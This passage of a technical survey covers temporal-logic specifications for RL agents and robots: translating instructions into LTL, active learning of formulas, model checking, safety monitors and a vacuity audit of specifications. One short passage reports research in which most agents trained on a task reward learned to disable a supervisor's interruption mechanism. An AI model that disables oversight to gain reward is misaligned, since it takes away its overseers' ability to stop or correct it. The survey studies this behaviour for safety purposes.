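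F street5 ∧ G ¬parking2.

The output is always well formed, but the program can produce only formulas that the questions cover. The accuracy is therefore

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{covered})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{covered}).$$

In a dataset of 678 robot instructions, the questions covered the intended formula for 674 (99.4%), but accuracy was 80.0%. Almost all the errors therefore came from wrong answers rather than gaps in the list.

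For nested formulas, a second version chooses the symbol for each open position, starting with the outermost operator. One instruction is that each time the robot is at street 5, it must avoid parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. The program builds the formula for this instruction in five rounds, choosing G, then →, then *street5* and U, and so on. A wrong choice near the start affects every later choice.

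Schön and colleagues compared these translators with small language models that they had trained on the same data, and with two large models that had no such training. The shares of formulas equivalent to the reference were:

| Translator | Robot instructions | Unseen formula patterns | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
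| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |

The unseen patterns, meaning those absent from training, come from Bayat and colleagues' data. The second version of the classifier was used for these, and the single-pass version for the other two datasets. The single-pass version took about 0.06 seconds per instruction on an older laptop and about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The rover's commands come from the same patterns as the questions, so the list necessarily covers them all.

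The list of questions also fixes the meaning of ambiguous words. Schön and colleagues translate "stay out of a place until you reach another" with the operator U, which requires the robot to reach the second place. They drew on an older collection of specification patterns that uses a weaker "until", which doesn't require this. A user who tells the robot to stay out of the parking lot until it reaches house 4 could mean either, but isn't shown the choice.

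Language models can also write a reward machine directly instead of a formula. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the machine, the code for its labelling functions and a short description of the subtask at each machine state. A second model critiques the result, and a person can correct it. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current description, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help with a red one. With these machines, agents learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world. They also solved three grid tasks that required long sequences of steps, on which the comparison agents learned nothing. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, larger models wrote correct machines more often, as judged by another language model rather than by a logical check against a reference.

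### Catching a mismatch before training

One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues translate with fixed rules instead of a language model, which could hide an error, so the description follows the formula exactly. But their rule for φ U ψ produces "φ holds until ψ holds", which has the same ambiguity that misled most of the students who explained their reasoning aloud. A user could approve the description and still expect the weaker meaning.

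To distinguish the two versions of "the red light is on in exactly one state", a program could show the user a trace that only one version allows, such as {red}, ∅, {red}, ∅, ∅, …, and let the user say whether it is acceptable. If the user rejects it, the version that allows it must be wrong. The user can judge the trace without knowing any LTL, as long as they know what the light should do.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this into a procedure for finding an LTLf formula:

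1. The user labels a few initial traces as acceptable or not.
2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size and nesting depth that agree with the labels, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and progresses both formulas along possible traces until it finds one on which they disagree.
4. The user labels that trace. The program removes every formula that disagrees with the label, and if the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
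5. If no trace separates the two, they are equivalent and the program drops the rival without asking. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until no rivals remain.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The intended formula is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), and at one point the program's hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver). The program shows the user the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The trace satisfies the hypothesis because a delivery follows each pickup, but the user rejects it because the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first. The program reached the intended formula after 16 labelled traces with a hint in words that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

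Roy and Huang prove that the procedure ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is on the list, the labels are correct, and the program can always find a separating trace when one exists. In the worst case, after the initial traces, the procedure needs one fewer question than there are different meanings on the list. In practice it needed far fewer. It succeeded in all 180 runs, which covered 36 target formulas and lists of up to 5.1 million candidates. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any trace was allowed, and 12.5 when the traces had to be possible in a particular environment.

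In the second case, the guarantee covers only that environment. In a taxi simulation, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" hold on the same possible traces, because every delivery requires a pickup. The program can't distinguish the two formulas, and which one it returns matters only if someone uses it in a different environment.

Another version compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round, which usually saves a few questions but can end the search too early. Roy and Huang therefore tested its final formula on random traces. If the formula agrees with the user on all of P independent traces, then at confidence 1 − δ its error rate on such traces is at most

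$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P}.$$

If 60 random traces show no difference between two formulas, we can be 95% confident that the formulas disagree on at most about 5% of such traces. But in the environments, 60 random traces exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 traces exposed 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the intended one on at most 0.2% of random behaviour. A trained agent doesn't behave randomly, so it may much more often produce the rare traces on which the formulas differ.

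In all these experiments, a simulated user labelled every trace correctly. A single wrong label would permanently remove the intended formula from the list. Wrong hints reduced the success rate to between 54% and 74% when the program used them to narrow the list. Using hints only to decide which rivals to try first avoided this problem. Formula size also limits the method. F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail has size nine by Roy and Huang's count. One search up to that size, which allowed less nesting than this formula needs, generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

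ConformalNL2LTL, which Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is instead designed to ask for help only when a translation is uncertain. According to English, Walker and colleagues, the system builds the formula by asking a language model a series of questions, and passes a question to a person if the model is too uncertain. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold.

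In its basic form, conformal prediction starts with a calibration set of examples whose correct answers are known. Each example gets a score, which is higher when the model assigned the correct answer a lower probability. With 99 examples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. For a new question, the program keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold, and this set contains the correct answer with probability at least 95%. If only one answer remains, the program can use it; otherwise it refers the question to a person. For the guarantee to cover a whole formula, the calibration has to account for all the steps together, because ten independent steps that were each right 95% of the time would all be right only about 60% of the time.

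This guarantee holds on average over instructions like those in the calibration set, and doesn't give the probability that a particular translation is right. It may fail if users start to phrase instructions differently or ask for new kinds of task. It also assumes that people answer the difficult questions correctly. A translation counts as correct if it agrees with the reference formula, so if the people who wrote those formulas habitually left out a G, the system could leave it out too and still meet its 95% target.

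## What can be checked in a formal instruction that cannot be checked in a sentence?

Once a designer has chosen a formula, a program can answer questions about it that no program can reliably answer about a sentence. Vaezipoor and colleagues list "unambiguous semantics" among the advantages of formal languages, and *Jaxolotl* repeats the phrase. It means that the definitions of the operators fix whether any given trace satisfies any given formula. Several different checks follow from this, and some need much more information than others:

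| Question | What the program needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can any trace satisfy the formula? | The formula | Exact |
| Are two formulas equivalent, or does one imply the other? | Both formulas | Exact |
| Does a recorded trace satisfy the formula? | The formula and the labelled trace | Exact, but an unfinished trace may leave it undecided |
| How likely is a policy to satisfy the formula? | The policy and a known, finite model of the environment | Exact |
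| The same, without such a model | The policy and many test runs | An estimate |

### Checking the formula alone

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. A program can test this by searching the formula's automaton for a path from the initial state to an accepting state. For F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬nail, the trace {key}, {door} follows such a path.

Suppose a colleague adds a rule that the key must not leave its room, and writes it as G(key → G ¬door), which means that once the agent reaches the key, it may never be at the door. The automaton for the combined formula has no path to an accepting state, so the designer learns about the conflict before training begins.

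The same test can compare two formulas, because φ implies ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. The key-door-nails formula implies the version that stops forbidding nails once the agent reaches the door,

¬nail U (key ∧ X(¬nail U door)).

The reverse is false, because the trace {key}, {door}, {nail} satisfies only the second formula.

The sentence "get the key, then go to the door, and avoid nails" leaves it unclear whether the agent may step on a nail after reaching the door. A designer can ask people or a language model what it means, but they may disagree, and no calculation can decide who is right. To write the instruction as a temporal-logic formula, the designer has to choose one meaning.

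A satisfiable formula can still be impossible to satisfy in a particular environment. For example, an agent cannot reach the door while avoiding nails if the only route crosses one. A program needs the map to detect this.

### Checking a trace

Running the automaton on a recorded trace shows whether the trace satisfies the formula and, if not, which step violates it. On the straight walk over the nail, that step is position 1. A program can also run this check while the agent is still acting, which researchers call runtime monitoring.

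A basic monitor can record only one violation, because the automaton never leaves its dead state. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wanted to count repeated mistakes by robots. One of their rules is that a robot must hold an object stably until it releases it:

G(grasped → (stable U released)).

Each rule has a second formula that describes recovery. Once the robot recovers, the program resets the monitor so that the monitor can record a second unstable grasp.

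### Checking a policy

A policy can produce many different traces, so checking one trace doesn't show how likely the policy is to satisfy the formula. If the environment is a known, finite MDP, combining it with the policy gives a Markov chain, a system with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate that probability.

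Suppose the agent has the key and is next to both the door and a nail. Each attempt to reach the door succeeds with probability 0.8, slips onto the nail with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If the episode ends at the door, the satisfaction probability x is given by

$$x=0.8+0.1x,\qquad x=\tfrac{8}{9}\approx 0.89.$$

This also works for a neural policy. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies trained networks to known MDPs and checks the resulting chains with the model checker Storm. The check uses only the action the network chooses in each state, so how the network chooses it doesn't matter. Storm can also calculate the best probability any policy could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses this figure to judge policies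 written by language models.

An exact check can even determine whether *G F goal* holds, which no finite set of test runs could do. The program finds the groups of states that the chain never leaves and checks whether each contains an accepting automaton state.

Most deep reinforcement learning takes place in environments with too many states to list or with unknown transition probabilities. Neural network verifiers don't solve this problem by themselves. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), tools such as Marabou verify a single pass through a network, which covers one decision rather than an episode. The paper also describes MOSAIC, which replaces the combined network and environment with a simplified MDP that a model checker can handle. The guarantee then depends on how well the simplified model covers the real system.

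The usual alternative is to run the policy many times and count successes. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shields for reinforcement learning, uses a standard bound on the number of runs. To estimate a probability to within t with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

independent runs. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 runs. *Jaxolotl* uses 512 episodes per policy and formula, for which this bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.06.

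The shield in *RECREG* can also apply exact model checking to a model learned from experience. The calculation is exact, but the result is only as accurate as the learned transition probabilities.

### How researchers judge a sentence

Programs often check whether a robot has done what a sentence told it to do. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, pairs every sentence with a hand-coded test of the simulator's state (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026). *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) requires LIBERO's test to hold for ten steps in a row, so that a brief contact doesn't count as success.

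Such a test is itself a formal specification, written in code instead of logic. It gives an exact answer on a recorded state, just as a monitor does on a recorded trace. The two main differences are that these tests usually check only whether the goal was reached, not what happened on the way, and that someone has to write one for every task. Vaezipoor and colleagues cite the second difference as a reason to use LTL, since a program can derive the reward from any formula.

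Researchers can also ask a person or another model to judge the result. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares a temporal-logic monitor with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from 2024, on recordings of real robots. The monitor was substantially more reliable at recognising the phases of a task, and identified their order correctly in four of five episodes. The test was small, and newer models may be much better judges.

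Sentences can describe more than formulas can, because a formula's propositions have to be defined first. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) uses instructions that involve categories, comparisons, counting and negation. LTL can express negation, but someone has to define propositions for size and kind before it can express "put the smallest cup with the others of its kind". *STeP* (2026), a system that plans robot actions from temporal-logic specifications, can't generalise to entirely new tasks because its predicates and skills are fixed. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) proposes giving robots formulas instead of sentences, using predicates such as *on(cup, plate)*, but each benchmark still has to supply its own predicates.

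### Sentences for the robot, formulas for the monitor

A designer can instruct a robot with a sentence and use a monitor to check its behaviour against a formula, which the robot may never be given. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a sentence and produce movements. The benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks, such as moving a jar or putting an object in a drawer.

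Each task has a test for success and a separate LTLf formula for safety. In the jar tasks, for example, the robot has to close the jar before lifting it. Peng and colleagues write such rules with W, a weaker "until":

$$\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi=(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)\vee\mathsf{G}\,\varphi.$$

With U, a robot that never touched the jar would break the rule.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on demonstrations that satisfied the formulas, but each policy still violated the safety formula in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. π0 and π0.5 had nearly the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 violated the formula in 23.8% of runs and π0.5 in 17.5%, a difference that a test of success alone would have missed.

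The safety rate alone was misleading too. Before fine-tuning, the three policies tested were safe in 78% to 83% of runs but succeeded in less than 2%. In half to four-fifths of their safe runs, the robot never touched a task object. Peng and colleagues call these runs "vacuous-safe" and separate them out with the equation

$$P(\text{violation})=P(\text{touch})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{touch}).$$

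For π0.5, fine-tuning raised the share of runs in which the robot touched something from 41% to 84%, and lowered the share of those runs in which it violated the formula from 54% to 21%. The overall violation rate is the product of these two shares, so it fell only from 22% to 18%. For SmolVLA, a smaller policy, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37%, even though the robot violated the formula less often once it had touched something.

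Huang and colleagues count violations per triggering event. For a rule that every released object must settle, each release is one event, and a robot that never releases anything gets no credit. Counting touches wouldn't show whether a rule about lifting applied, because a robot can touch a jar without lifting it.

They used this measure on seven policies in two simulators. In LIBERO, more successful policies had fewer violations per event, with a correlation of −0.99. In the more complex RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies it was not statistically significant. These results are therefore little evidence that greater skill makes robots less safe, but they show that skill doesn't guarantee safety. In food-plating tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per event, compared with 0.06 across all runs.

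Peng and colleagues also tested whether the robot benefits from seeing the safety rule. They fine-tuned separate copies of three policies with the rule left out, stated in English, or written in LTLf. On the jar tasks, the shares of runs without a violation, among those in which the robot touched a task object, were:

| Policy | Rule left out | English | LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61% | 74% | 69% |
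| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| SmolVLA | 30% | 42% | 33% |

English instructions worked best for all three policies, probably because the policies build on models trained on ordinary language. On tasks with stacked objects, neither form helped consistently. A formula can therefore be better than a sentence for grading a robot but not for instructing it. Some policies use both as instructions. *Logic-VLA*, for example, takes a sentence for the task and a formula for additional requirements.

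These monitors depend on exact information from the simulator, such as object positions and contacts. When Peng and colleagues moved to a physical robot arm, a human operator judged the runs. Across 12 matched settings, the correlation between simulator and robot was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The simulator showed what kinds of unsafe behaviour to expect, but not how often.

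### Satisfying a clause without using it

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, develops a more precise test of whether a clause mattered. The main example uses FrozenLake, a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause means that if the agent visits a square called *act*, it must be at *reset* then or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits *act* and later *reset*, and the other never visits *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the first shows that the agent can carry out a reset.

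The test checks whether a successful trace would still satisfy the formula if *reset* could never be true. Replacing *reset* with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids *act* satisfies this stricter formula, so its success does not depend on the reset, while the other path violates it.

Let φ be the original formula, ψ the part being tested, and φ* the stricter formula. The vacuity score of a policy π is

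$$V_\psi(\pi)=P(\tau\models\varphi^*\mid\tau\models\varphi),$$

where τ is a trace produced by π. If 70% of a policy's successful traces avoid *act* and the rest visit *act* and then *reset*, the score is 0.7. If the policy never satisfies φ, the score is undefined.

The test gives no useful information about the key-door-nails formula. To make G ¬nail stricter, the program replaces *nail* with "true", and no trace satisfies G ¬true. *nail* therefore scores 0 for every policy that ever succeeds, even on a map without nails. Bacchiani flags parts like this, which every successful trace needs, and doesn't treat them as ordinary evidence.

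A high score can be the environment's doing. If a wall surrounded *act*, every policy would score 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score among all policies whose satisfaction probability is at least some level η:

$$V_\psi^{\min}(\eta)=\min_{\pi:\,P(\pi\models\varphi)\ge\eta}V_\psi(\pi).$$

In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so an agent that avoids *act* could have satisfied the formula without avoiding it. Finding the floor requires a search over all policies, which is possible here because the environments are small, known MDPs with a fixed episode length.

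A third measure, matched-reference excess, compares a policy's score with the average score of other trained policies that have nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward. A positive excess means the policy uses the clause less than those policies do.

### Six explanations for the same result

Bacchiani trained agents with three rewards: the environment's own reward, a reward for satisfying the formula, and a version of the second with potential-based shaping. The audit sorts the results into six "regimes":

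| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies use the clause to different extents, depending on the training reward | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every reward | Taxi: no agent entered the situation that triggers a maintenance visit |
| Attenuation | The clause's role varies, but the reward doesn't explain why | Office: agents collected coffee and mail in either order |
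| Reward–satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the highest task reward is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula | Safe Interruptibility: the task reward favours disabling an off switch |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some rewards don't reliably lead to it | A 9 by 9 grid with coloured squares and bombs |
| Specification-ablation hazard | A proposed change to the formula can't isolate the clause's effect | Published task formulas |

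In FrozenLake, with 50 training runs per reward, agents trained only to satisfy the formula tended to avoid *act*, with an average excess of +0.237 (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325). With shaping, the average excess was −0.165, so these agents used the reset more than similar agents did. With the environment's own reward, it was −0.073, which was not clearly different from zero. Further checks varied the size of the reward, the learning settings and the learning algorithm, but the result still comes from a single environment.

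In the interruption task, the formula forbids pressing the button that stops a supervisor from interrupting the agent. Of the 50 agents trained on the environment's reward, 47 pressed it, while none of the agents trained on the formula did. The agents trained on the formula satisfied it with probability 0.5, the highest any policy could achieve.

On the 9 by 9 grid, all 28 agents trained with shaping learned to satisfy the formula. None of the 28 trained on satisfaction alone did, even when Bacchiani extended training to two million episodes. A vacuity score would be undefined for the agents that failed, and their failure is not evidence about whether the formula can be satisfied.

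The evidence for invariance in Taxi is less direct. Every agent avoided the maintenance warning, but there were only five runs per reward. Agents can all make the same choice without the environment forcing it, and only a floor of 1 would prove that they had to avoid the warning.

### Why removing a clause may reveal nothing

Bacchiani proves that a researcher cannot always find out whether a clause influenced training by weakening or removing it, retraining, and comparing the policies. Suppose a formula φ_strong implies a weaker formula φ_weak, and some policy satisfies φ_strong with probability 1. That policy also satisfies φ_weak with probability 1, so it earns the maximum reward under both.

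For example, a researcher could train one agent on the key-door-nails formula and another on F(key ∧ X F door) alone. The detour around the nail is optimal for both. If both agents take the detour, the second may have chosen it by chance, and the nail clause could still have ruled out the straight walk for the first. If only the first takes the detour, the second may have picked the straight walk from several equally good routes. The theorem also covers the shaping used in these experiments, because the shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

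The proof assumes an undiscounted reward at the end of a fixed-length episode. If the agent instead earned a discounted reward on reaching the door, the four-move walk would be strictly better than the six-move detour under the weaker formula. The comparison could then reveal the clause's influence.

Bacchiani also ran a comparison that the theorem doesn't cover. In FrozenLake, one objective required visiting *act* and the other prohibited it. All 50 agents in each group learned their objective, and the two groups visited clearly different squares (p = 0.0005). This shows that the method can detect an effect when the instructions are opposites, which is an easy case, but it doesn't show how to measure the influence of one clause in an ordinary specification.

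To see how common the problem is, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications, made up of 149 formulas from the work on DeepLTL and 24 reward-machine tasks. The program tested 4,526 occurrences (places where part of a formula appears). It rejected a proposed weakening if the result was always true or always false, or if weakening another occurrence gave the same result. In F(key ∧ X F door), for instance, replacing *door* with "true" has the same effect as replacing *F door* with "true", so retraining couldn't separate the influence of *door* from that of *F door*.

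The program found 3,482 such collisions and 1,297 occurrences required in every successful trace, with some overlap. Only 631 occurrences, about 14%, passed this screen, and none in the DeepLTL files passed every check. These figures don't mean that the other specifications are faulty. Collisions are common partly because the program counts nested parts separately. The result shows that automatically deleting parts of a formula is a poor way to measure their influence.

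For deep networks in large environments, the vacuity score would have to be estimated from sampled successful traces, which is straightforward if the agent succeeds often enough. Estimating the floor is much harder, because it requires searching for policies that satisfy the formula while using the clause as much as possible.

### When the propositions or the formula are wrong

Satisfiability, equivalence and implication don't depend on detectors, so these results stay correct if the robot mistakes a bolt for a key. Trace and policy checks can go wrong, because the false detection that misleads a monitor can also lead a model checker to report a satisfaction probability of 1 for a robot that never has the key. The vacuity test doesn't catch the error either, since it shows only that the trace needed *key* to be true, not whether the robot had the key. A designer who knows the detector's error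 rates can include them in the model and calculate the probability for the true trace, but the result then depends on those rates being right.

If the formula is wrong, every check can give a correct answer about the wrong task. Comparing two formulas can show that they differ, but a person still has to say which one describes the intended task.

The vacuity audit can expose some of these mistakes. For example, designers often leave out a G and write red → F blue. If the red light is always off at the start, the vacuity score and the floor for the blue light are both 1, which should prompt the designer to recheck the formula. With the intended formula, G(red → F blue), the vacuity score falls as soon as some successful traces contain a red light.

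No such warning appears if the designer forgot a requirement altogether. The key-door-nails formula has no clause about holes, so the audit cannot test for them, and a monitor will not flag a run in which the agent falls into one after reaching the door. Peng and colleagues make the same point about their own results, where "safe" means only that the robot broke none of the written rules. A person watching the run can notice a hole without a proposition for it, so it is worth having people review some of the runs that a monitor has passed.
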